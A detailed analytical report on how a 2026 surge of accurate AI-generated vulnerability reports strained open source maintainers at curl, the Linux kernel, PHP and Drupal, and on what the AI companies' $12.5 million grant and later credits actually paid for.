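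Stenberg says the fix itself is usually quick. The rest of the ten hours spent on a vulnerability goes on finding out which versions have the flaw, writing the advisory, and agreeing on the details with the person who reported it. At three person-hours per report, assessment alone would have taken 30 person-hours a day during the October peak of ten reports a day, equivalent to nearly four people working full time, including weekends.

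Stenberg's account in his May post *The pressure* fits this calculation. He wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, on top of a working week that was normally about 50 hours. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Slop had annoyed him, but he could close a false report and forget about it, whereas he felt obliged to fix the flaws described in accurate reports. Some of curl's paying customers also had contracts that entitled them to secure releases.

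curl therefore began to limit the work. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which the team called the "summer of bliss". One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to parts of the code they had been neglecting. He was also on the security teams of some other projects that took no break, and their reports had not really slowed down.

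The team had feared a rush of reports when it reopened on 3 August, but few came at first. By 5 September curl had a long queue again, mostly from Aisle. Later that month Aisle sent another 160 issues, which it correctly labelled as ordinary bugs. Because of the label, nobody had to spend hours checking whether they were emergencies. The team could deal with them in any order and without a deadline, and many came with a proposed fix.

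The October peak led to a more lasting change. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October, curl wanted people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. Each report would still take as much work, but more people could share it. The flood of reports thus made users somewhat less secure, as well as taking up maintainers' evenings, because attackers can read about these flaws before users have a fixed version. Stenberg called this early disclosure unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it.

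### Google's bounty and the Linux Foundation's survey

Other evidence suggests that slop persisted in some places. At the beginning of October, Google, one of the funders, paused the bounty programme for its open source software. It blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Kelly, 2026, *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, ITPro). The pause came in the same week as Stenberg's talk, in which he said that curl's slop rate was staying low.

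The two statements may conflict less than they seem. ITPro called the submissions AI slop, but the statement it quoted said only that they were automated and mostly not valid. A bounty programme pays for vulnerabilities, so it can reject a report of a real but harmless bug as invalid. The vast majority of curl's reports were also invalid by that standard, even in the months when Stenberg praised their quality. Without a breakdown of the reports Google rejected, it is impossible to say how many described flaws that didn't exist.

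If Google really was receiving much more slop than curl, its bounty is an obvious explanation, because Google was still offering money for reports after curl had stopped. False reports to curl also became rare within about two months after curl ended its own bounty, which fits this explanation.

But bounties can't explain everything that changed. curl still received some slop in February, after it had stopped paying. Ruby, which had a bounty in HackerOne's earlier comparison, told Stenberg in April that it was seeing the same improvement. Ending curl's bounty also gave nobody a new reason to send good reports, yet curl soon received a record number of them. Most plausibly, better AI tools produced the good reports, while the loss of the reward kept some careless senders away. Google's programme would then have received both good and careless reports.

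Google's decision also shows that money alone doesn't solve the triage problem. Google can afford to hire more security engineers, but it still chose to stop the reports, as curl's volunteers had done in July.

The Linux Foundation survey that estimated slop at a quarter of incoming pull requests covered 234 open source contributors and maintainers, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 26 October 2026). For projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was almost a third. Maintainers of these large projects named burnout as their top concern about AI-assisted work, while those of smaller projects worried more about the quality of the code.

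The survey is good evidence that maintainers are tired but weaker evidence about slop. Its percentages are respondents' own estimates and cover code changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which could include good changes written with AI. Only some of the 234 people work on large projects, so the gap between a quarter and a third may not mean much. Most importantly, the survey was about pull requests, not security reports, and Zorz himself cited curl's security reports as a sign that the problem can ease.

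curl's pull requests don't fit a simple story either. In October Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted ones of mixed quality, some from people who apparently didn't understand what their own agent had written. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. But by 21 November more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record, and some of the newcomers were fixing the bugs that other people's AI tools had found. Stenberg had to spend more time reviewing, and thought it was ultimately a good thing.

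### The Linux kernel

Kroah-Hartman said in April that "all open source projects" were now getting real reports. Google's experience suggests this was too sweeping, but it was a fair description of the kernel. By November AI had become so common there that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees the kernel, stopped pointing out which fixes were due to it. According to *On peut simplement le tenir pour acquis*, a Numerama article by Baba Aissa (2026), he said that a large part of the current work came from AI-related fixes and that people could simply take this for granted.

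Torvalds also passed on a first sign of a lull in one of the kernel's subsystems, the parts into which its developers divide the work. It's too early to conclude much from this, since curl had a lull in August that was followed by the busiest weeks of its year. Still, the supply of old flaws is limited, and this could be the start of a slowdown. Stenberg mentioned a comparison with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if it fails. Fuzzing uncovered many bugs when projects first adopted it, and some people expect AI discoveries to level off in the same way within a few years. That depends on whether the tools stop improving and how many new flaws developers add in the meantime.

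Maintainers can also reduce the number of reports by removing code. Techrights blamed AI-written reports for one such removal from Linux, but a smaller removal from curl has a clearer history. In September 2025 a researcher using the AI tool ZeroPath found a security flaw in curl's support for krb5-ftp, a way of logging in to file servers. An attacker couldn't reach the flaw, but only because the feature was already broken for another reason. Stenberg wrote that curl removed the feature as a direct result. Deleting code that hardly anyone uses is sensible maintenance that ends future reports about it and harms only the people who still depend on it.

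Companies with large paid security teams saw the same rise. Stenberg's October slides give the number of vulnerabilities that several of them fixed in batches of updates in spring 2026. Chrome's number rose from 30 to 127 and Apple's from 20 to at least 52, while Microsoft fixed a near-record 167. Two of the funders, Google and Microsoft, were therefore dealing with a surge themselves, but they had employees to do the work. By autumn, according to LeMagIT's *Vulnérabilités* (2026), open source foundations were looking for a way to benefit from AI without overloading maintainers. Some people at one of them, the Eclipse Foundation, were discussing whether to make the use of AI for security compulsory.

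### From slop to workload

"Slop" is therefore a poor word for most of what curl and the kernel received after March. Stenberg, who did more than anyone to publicise the problem, now objects to the word because the reports are usually correct, "even if much too wordy". Sourav Rudra's account of curl, published on 19 March, was accurate for 2025 and January 2026 but already out of date. The Linux Foundation's neutral word "findings", which looked evasive in March, suits the later reports better.

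The complaint about workload has become stronger. Stenberg still hears the advice that maintainers should ban the senders or ignore the reports. That made some sense when the reports were false, but it makes none now that most of them are accurate. The funders are also more directly involved. In 2025 strangers sent curl the output of chatbots that nobody could identify, but in November 2026 Anthropic itself sent 45 findings, and 25 more in early December. The second batch arrived just before a release, when 19 vulnerabilities were already waiting for publication, so the team put it aside.

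That doesn't make Anthropic responsible for the surge in reports. curl had asked for the scans, and Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found and reported the same problems. Aisle, which gave nothing to the grant, had sent most of the reports in the queue in September. Critics who want AI companies to pay for this work can no longer rely mainly on the comparison with pollution, because each true report leaves the software safer. They have to argue instead that companies that make flaws easy to find should help pay to fix them.

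The same argument applies to the companies that use the software. In May Stenberg asked more of the businesses that depend on curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers. No new customers signed up, even though the pause in July gave them a good reason to. Curl kept handling security problems for paying customers during the pause, while everyone else had to wait until August.

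## What the money bought, and whether the grant was public relations

Several critics in March treated the grant as public relations. Companies seldom give money anonymously, so some publicity was inevitable, and the question is whether maintainers also benefited. If the grant was useful, we would expect the money to have reached the people who maintain software and paid for staff who fix flaws as well as find them. We would also expect the recipients to have published their results, and the funding to have lasted longer than the press coverage. Finally, we would expect the funders to have changed their own conduct, for example by checking their tools' findings before sending them to volunteers. A company that only wanted good press would have little reason to do that, since hardly anyone outside a project would notice.

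A month after the grant, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after Kubernetes, gave a more practical list of requests in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). It asked companies to pay for AI tokens, computing power and professional triage, and to free expert employees from other work to find flaws, fix them and publish the fixes.

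### Security engineers in residence

Most of the spending since March that outsiders can trace has gone on people. In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began its Security Engineers in Residence programme. Each engineer works under contract to an organisation that looks after a programming language or a large project, and Alpha-Omega gives that organisation a grant. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, the programme has 26 engineers and funds 11 "ecosystems": Rust, PHP, JavaScript and Node.js, Ruby, Perl, Erlang and Elixir, Drupal, Eclipse, FreeBSD, the Linux kernel, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organises security audits.

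The engineers search for flaws, with and without AI, and confirm them before reporting them to maintainers. When strangers report a flaw, the engineers help judge how serious it is, develop the fix and coordinate its release. They also help in emergencies and write down their methods for others to reuse. Alpha-Omega stresses that the engineers do not audit projects or enforce anything.

The fund projects that over six months the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings and answer about 380 requests for help from maintainers. It extrapolated these figures from two-week surveys of the engineers and says they are not audited totals. If all 26 engineers spent 40 hours a week on findings alone, they would have 3.7 hours for each one, so the projection is at least plausible. But it is a poor measure of how much safer the software became, because it counts a false finding that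 an engineer read and rejected the same as a flaw that an engineer fixed. The projection is still an improvement on the anecdotes that Michael Winser relied on in July.

The first contracts were for six months, and Alpha-Omega has since renewed the programme for another six. This counts against the idea that the jobs existed for the announcements. The renewal doesn't show that the funders gave more money, since Alpha-Omega may have paid for it from existing funds. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for a security engineer, 26 engineers would cost $6.5 million a year, about half of the $12.5 million. The true cost is probably lower, because some work part time.

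Like Alpha-Omega's earlier grants, the programme works through organisations that can already manage staff. A small PHP library benefits only if the engineer for PHP finds time for it. curl is written in C and doesn't obviously belong to any of the 11 ecosystems.

OSTIF's team is the main attempt to reach projects like that. Woeste writes in *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)* that its six researchers work full time on unusual cases and projects with little support. They had a backlog of about 450 reported issues. At three hours each, they could triage these in about six weeks if no new ones arrived, though fixing them would take longer. A researcher reviews each issue and submits the report, so maintainers deal with a person who can answer questions.

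### Results at PHP and Drupal

The PHP Foundation pays developers to work on PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 18 May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced that Alpha-Omega would fund a six-month full-time security job and some related work. The foundation gave the job to Volker Dusch, one of the managers of the PHP 8.5 release, and asked him to plan how the work could continue afterwards.

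The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) gives Dusch's first results. He and some volunteers had scanned over 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages, spoken to 35 maintainers and reported hundreds of possible vulnerabilities. These reports had already led to nearly a hundred public fixes. About 200 code repositories had applied the same fix, which Dusch counted once to avoid inflating the total.

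The foundation had expected its team to help maintainers cope with low-effort AI-generated reports, but few maintainers asked for that. Maintainers told Dusch that the reports had become much better, and many were using their own coding agents to check them. A developer at GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop, also wrote in June that most AI-generated reports were now "quite good" (*Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports*, 2026). Dusch was more useful with complicated flaws. Maintainers sometimes need a working attack to test whether a flaw is real, and ordinary AI models may refuse to help write one. Dusch had access to models with fewer of these restrictions.

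In June he wrote that he had not yet been able to help PHP's core developers much, and that the reports they received were harder to handle than those sent to ordinary packages. In September the foundation used the same grant to hire a second person, Daniel Scherzer, for a short period. According to *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026), he was to work through the outstanding issues in PHP's core, many of which were useful improvements rather than vulnerabilities.

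Six weeks later, a large share of the world's websites went down during an emergency over flaws in that core, as Quintin (2026) wrote in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation. Goodtech's *Failles générées par l'IA* (2026) reports that one flaw had been in PHP for ten years before OpenAI and the security company Calif found it with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 27 October, over 33 million servers were still open to attack.

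It would be unfair to call the grant a failure because two people missed a flaw that everyone else had missed for a decade. Dusch's decision to start with the packages also made sense, since his scans there produced clear results that maintainers could act on quickly. But the episode gives an idea of the scale of the problem. The programme provided one full-time engineer for one of the world's most widely used programming languages, and he had to divide his time between the language and hundreds of packages.

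Drupal, a PHP system for building websites, used its money differently. Its grant became public on 19 May, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Secures Alpha-Omega Grant for AI-Era Security Work* (2026). Drupal does not let engineers approve their own fixes. Farriss writes in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that a single full-time engineer would therefore have found flaws faster than the volunteers could review the fixes. The Drupal Association instead pays several people to work part-time. Drew Webber looks for flaws and writes fixes, Greg Knaddison and Michael Hess review them, and Neil Drumm works on the systems that distribute Drupal's code.

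Knaddison and Hess already belonged to Drupal's volunteer security team, and the grant now pays for some of the hours they would otherwise have worked for free. This is the clearest example of the money reaching overloaded maintainers. In many other cases, it pays someone else to help them.

In its first six weeks the Drupal team resolved ten security issues, two more than it had promised for the whole six months, so the target was evidently too low to be a useful test. More impressively, Drupal published 256 security advisories from June to October, more than in the previous 30 months combined, according to Alpha-Omega. The monthly average was about 51, at least six times the earlier rate. The volunteers share the credit, and AI tools supplied many of the findings, but an advisory normally comes with a fix, so the figure reflects repairs as well as discoveries.

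Farriss concluded from those six weeks that Drupal's security work needs a lasting source of money that the community controls, "not one-time support". She thanked Alpha-Omega in the same post, so her criticism was not hostile.

### Which grants came from the $12.5 million

The clearest evidence of what the money bought comes from the Rust Foundation, which said that part of the $12.5 million pays for its security engineer, Jacob Finkelman. The evidence for the other recipients is weaker.

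| Recipient | What Alpha-Omega pays for | Evidence that it came from the $12.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rust Foundation | One full-time engineer, at first for six months | The foundation says so |
| PHP Foundation | One full-time engineer and a short-term second hire | Its announcement describes the March grant immediately before its own |
| Eclipse Foundation | Additional security engineering | It refers to new Alpha-Omega funding from "earlier this year" |
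| Drupal Association | A part-time team | The Rust Foundation calls it a parallel grant |
| OpenJS Foundation | One engineer for Node.js | It belongs to the same programme |
| Perl and Raku Foundation, CPAN Security Group | A $250,000 task force | It belongs to the same programme |

The Eclipse Foundation itself provided the details for Eclipse, and Wagar-Dirks gave those for Node.js in *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence*. Alpha-Omega gave the sum for Perl in a July post, and it is one of the few amounts published for these grants.

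It probably isn't possible to trace every dollar, because Alpha-Omega has other donors and would have made some grants in 2026 without the March money. But the programme with 26 engineers began two months after the announcement and is much larger than the individual posts Alpha-Omega had funded before, so it is reasonable to credit the grant with a good part of it. Nobody outside the fund can tell how much of the $12.5 million is left.

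Alpha-Omega has paid for other things too. It says it has published the results of audits of the encryption library Mbed TLS and of vLLM, a program for running AI models. The vLLM audit presumably interests AI companies more than it interests an overloaded volunteer, though a flaw in vLLM could affect a lot of people. In July, Alpha-Omega also moved to making grants in four rounds a year, so projects know when to apply.

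OpenSSF's share is much harder to trace. By May, OpenSSF had published a guide to security in the age of AI, written with the CNCF, and chosen eight people for its summer mentorship programme, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth* (2026). OpenSSF was already doing this kind of work before the grant, and nothing shows that the new money paid for either.

The results also show a difficulty with the grant's purpose, because an engineer whose job includes searching for flaws will add to the number that somebody has to fix. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation scans packages written in Erlang and Elixir, two related programming languages, as part of Alpha-Omega's programme. The number of CVEs in those packages rose from one in January to 80 in August, though some of that increase would have come anyway. Finding the flaws benefits users, and it benefits maintainers too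 if the engineer stays long enough to help.

### Credits and labour from the funders

Outside Alpha-Omega, the funders have mostly given non-cash support. Some months after Project Glasswing, Anthropic started the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers another $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Together, the two programmes offer up to $135 million in credits and $4 million in cash. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it sets the price and only has to provide the computing power.

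Credits pay for finding vulnerabilities, but fixes have come much more slowly than reports. *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (Atlantic Council, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's public record of its reports. By mid-June the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6%. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share was bound to rise, but the projects still had about 1,500 reports to deal with. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said it would do more to help fix flaws in open source projects (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Defender Advantage Fund's grants can also pay for patching.

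For comparison, PHP had nearly a hundred public fixes after Dusch's first month. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since some of the PHP fixes were presumably for minor problems. Still, they suggest that someone who reproduces each flaw and keeps in touch with the maintainer achieves a lot for the money.

OpenAI came closer to that approach with Patch the Planet, which pairs its models with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, in June, the engineers worked on 19 projects, filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which the maintainers had already accepted. "Anyone can file an issue, flex, and walk away," Trail of Bits wrote. Some of the changes were unrelated to vulnerabilities and added tests or features that maintainers had long wanted.

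This was a company's account of its own first week, when dozens of its engineers had cleared their schedules. Maintainers also did some of the work. At aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, they wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of hearing about the flaws. Trail of Bits said it had learned that finding bugs is now "the easy part". Most of the effort goes into confirming them, judging their severity and writing acceptable fixes.

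It also advised maintainers to explain what their project counts as a security problem, which takes little work. Without that explanation, AI models tend to rate everything as critical. Good documentation of this at one encryption library sharply reduced false findings. Finkelman, at the Rust Foundation, similarly recommends that projects write at least one sentence about what their software is and isn't for. The grant could never have paid for enough staff to cover Alpha-Omega's 10,000 projects, but advice like this can reach them.

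Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, is meant to stop companies from sending maintainers duplicate reports and conflicting fixes. Its members share a security incident response team and follow one procedure for disclosing flaws. All of the March funders' corporate groups joined, along with firms such as IBM, Cisco and JPMorganChase. The members promised engineers, expertise and money, but the Linux Foundation did not state the amounts.

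One member, Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open source vulnerabilities confirmed in recent months had a patch. Endor Labs sells security products, so he had a reason to emphasise the gap, but his figure is close to the one from Anthropic's records. Pat Opet of JPMorganChase wanted to judge Akrites by how many systems install the patches, a harder test than any the March funders set themselves.

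Some developers distrusted the plan. On a public security mailing list, Eli Schwartz wrote on 31 July that he had heard Akrites would declare itself the "maintainer of last resort" for projects that didn't fix their software fast enough. Wheeler (2026) replied by pointing to the promise in the announcement to send fixes back to each project on its maintainers' terms. Akrites is to take over only where a critical package has no active maintainer. That answers most of Schwartz's worry, but the Linux Foundation did not define "active", so it is unclear whether a volunteer who stops answering security reports for a month, as curl's maintainers did in July, would still qualify.

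In November, GitHub and Microsoft piloted a way to filter AI findings before maintainers see them. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If "thousands" means only 2,000, and each finding or report takes three hours to triage, maintainers would spend 6,000 hours on the raw findings but only about 300 on the checked reports.

This pilot is the best example since March of the funders changing their own conduct, because the companies did the sorting that volunteers would otherwise have had to do. But it covered only six projects, and in the same month curl's team itself had to sort the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner.

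### Gifts that advertise the donor

Each of these efforts also promotes something a funder sells. Glasswing introduced Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company now uses Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a scanning service for business customers. In its account of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits highly praises OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, saying it took less than a day to set up a testing system that would have taken an expert two or three weeks. Microsoft and GitHub promised Akrites their "AI technologies". A company that gives credits to a maintainer may also gain a regular user.

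The Atlantic Council article made a milder version of this objection. It called the March grant and similar commitments "a genuine start", but warned AI companies against using open source projects as a testing ground and treating the flaws they find "as leverage to win enterprise contracts". It also asked the companies to be more open. Two months after announcing what Mythos could do, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its record. Most of the other flaws had to stay secret until the projects fixed them, but the article pointed out that Anthropic could have published totals by type of flaw or by programming language without helping attackers.

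The reply is that the flaws are real and fixing them protects users whatever the donor's motive. Anthropic's scanner found curl's first high-severity flaw in almost three years, and an OpenAI model found the ten-year-old flaw in PHP before any criminal was known to have found it. Farriss credited Anthropic's tools with several of Drupal's findings. The Apache Software Foundation, which houses many widely used projects, scanned 230 code repositories with Mythos 5. The CNCF, speaking for maintainers, asked companies for tokens as well as people.

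That reply is strong about the software, but it doesn't address the maintainers' growing dependence on the funders. Dusch could help where others couldn't partly because he had access to models that most maintainers can't use. The AI companies decide who gets that access, on what terms and for how long. The restrictions may be justified on safety grounds, since the same models help attackers, but they leave volunteers needing a favour from the companies whose tools created much of their extra work. Drupal partly avoided this dependence by running open-weight models on its own machines to sort about 40,000 old emails to its security team. This also kept the contents private.

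The March 2026 grant, which critics called public relations, looks less promotional than the AI companies' later offers or anything else they contributed that year. A foundation that receives cash can hire whomever it likes, and paying a security engineer doesn't advertise any company's model.

The grant had another kind of conflict of interest. Alpha-Omega provided the first funding for Akrites, whose founding members include all the companies behind the March grant, so some of the donors' money may have gone to a body they helped found. The Linux Foundation didn't say how much Alpha-Omega gave or whether it came from the $12.5 million. Maintainers will benefit if Akrites reduces the number of duplicate reports, but the companies are large enough to have paid its starting costs directly.

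The Rust Foundation's job description is more encouraging. Finkelman is the contact for incoming reports, "including those arriving through initiatives like Project Glasswing". Anthropic's money therefore helps pay someone to handle reports that Anthropic's own project produces, which is roughly what people who want the polluter to pay were asking for.

### Criticism after March

Roy Schestowitz continued to attack the Linux Foundation on Techrights. In April he accused Anthropic of false marketing in his headlines, and on 12 May he wrote that the foundation was selling Anthropic's products after "Getting Bribed for Slop Marketing". His article contains no evidence of a secret payment, and Anthropic announced its donation publicly. The foundation may have praised Project Glasswing because its leaders thought the project would help. But Jim Zemlin recommended an Anthropic product to maintainers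 on the day Anthropic announced $2.5 million for two of the foundation's bodies, so readers had reason to treat his recommendation with some caution.

Akira Urushibata, whose messages Schestowitz reprinted, made a criticism that is easier to test. He wrote that, a month after Zemlin's post, maintainers were generally unaware of the offer and the foundation had issued no further statements. He also thought that Anthropic's restriction of Glasswing to a small group contradicted Zemlin's promise of wide access for maintainers. His doubts about access were reasonable, but the PHP and Drupal grants became public the following week, so the lack of news in early May was weak evidence that Alpha-Omega wasn't spending its money.

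Another contributor to the same mailing list, Lars, complained that the Linux Foundation spends only 2% to 3% of its budget on Linux and most of the rest on "really odd things". The percentage is right, but 64% of the budget, or $181.9 million, supports the foundation's projects, which include Kubernetes and Node.js. People may dislike the foundation's name, but spending on other open source software isn't evidence that AI companies have captured the foundation.

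OSNews counted six AI companies or heavy investors in AI, including Google and Microsoft, among the foundation's twelve platinum members, which each pay $500,000 a year in membership fees. Anthropic was a gold member, paying $100,000 a year. OSNews concluded that a large part of the foundation's money comes from companies desperate to sell AI to a sceptical public.

The fees alone don't support that. Six platinum memberships bring in $3 million a year, about 1% of the revenue the foundation forecast for 2025. The companies' real share is larger because they also pay in other ways, such as sponsorship and membership of individual projects, but the fees don't show how much larger. OSNews didn't mention the March grant, which would have helped its case. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic together pay $1.1 million a year in the fees it lists, and the $12.5 million grant was over 11 times as much.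 If money buys influence at the foundation, a grant of that size is more likely to have bought it than the membership fees.

By autumn, the main complaint was about who pays for open source maintenance in general. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported that authors at the ACM, a professional body for computer scientists, had warned that coding tools were adding to maintainers' work while many projects had no reliable income. On 23 October, in the week of the PHP emergency, Quintin argued that companies should fund the open source software they rely on. *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, says that the EFF wants companies to contribute people as well as money.

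The EFF's main figure was that the US National Vulnerability Database had received 13,000 new CVEs in a month, over 3% of the total of about 400,000 since 1988. Like the kernel's CVE count, this figure measures workload better than danger, but the EFF wants companies to pay for that work. Its demand covers every business that depends on open source, whether or not it sells AI. The March funders had at least paid something, unlike thousands of other companies that run PHP.

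The bodies that manage the grant agreed that it wasn't enough. OpenSSF wrote in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), published on 3 November, that the PHP flaws showed the need for sustained investment, and it recommended five steps to policymakers. Alpha-Omega's engineers have contracts for only six months at a time. Later in November, Politico Europe's cybersecurity reporter asked whether the recent outages might finally bring more support for critical projects, according to Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026).
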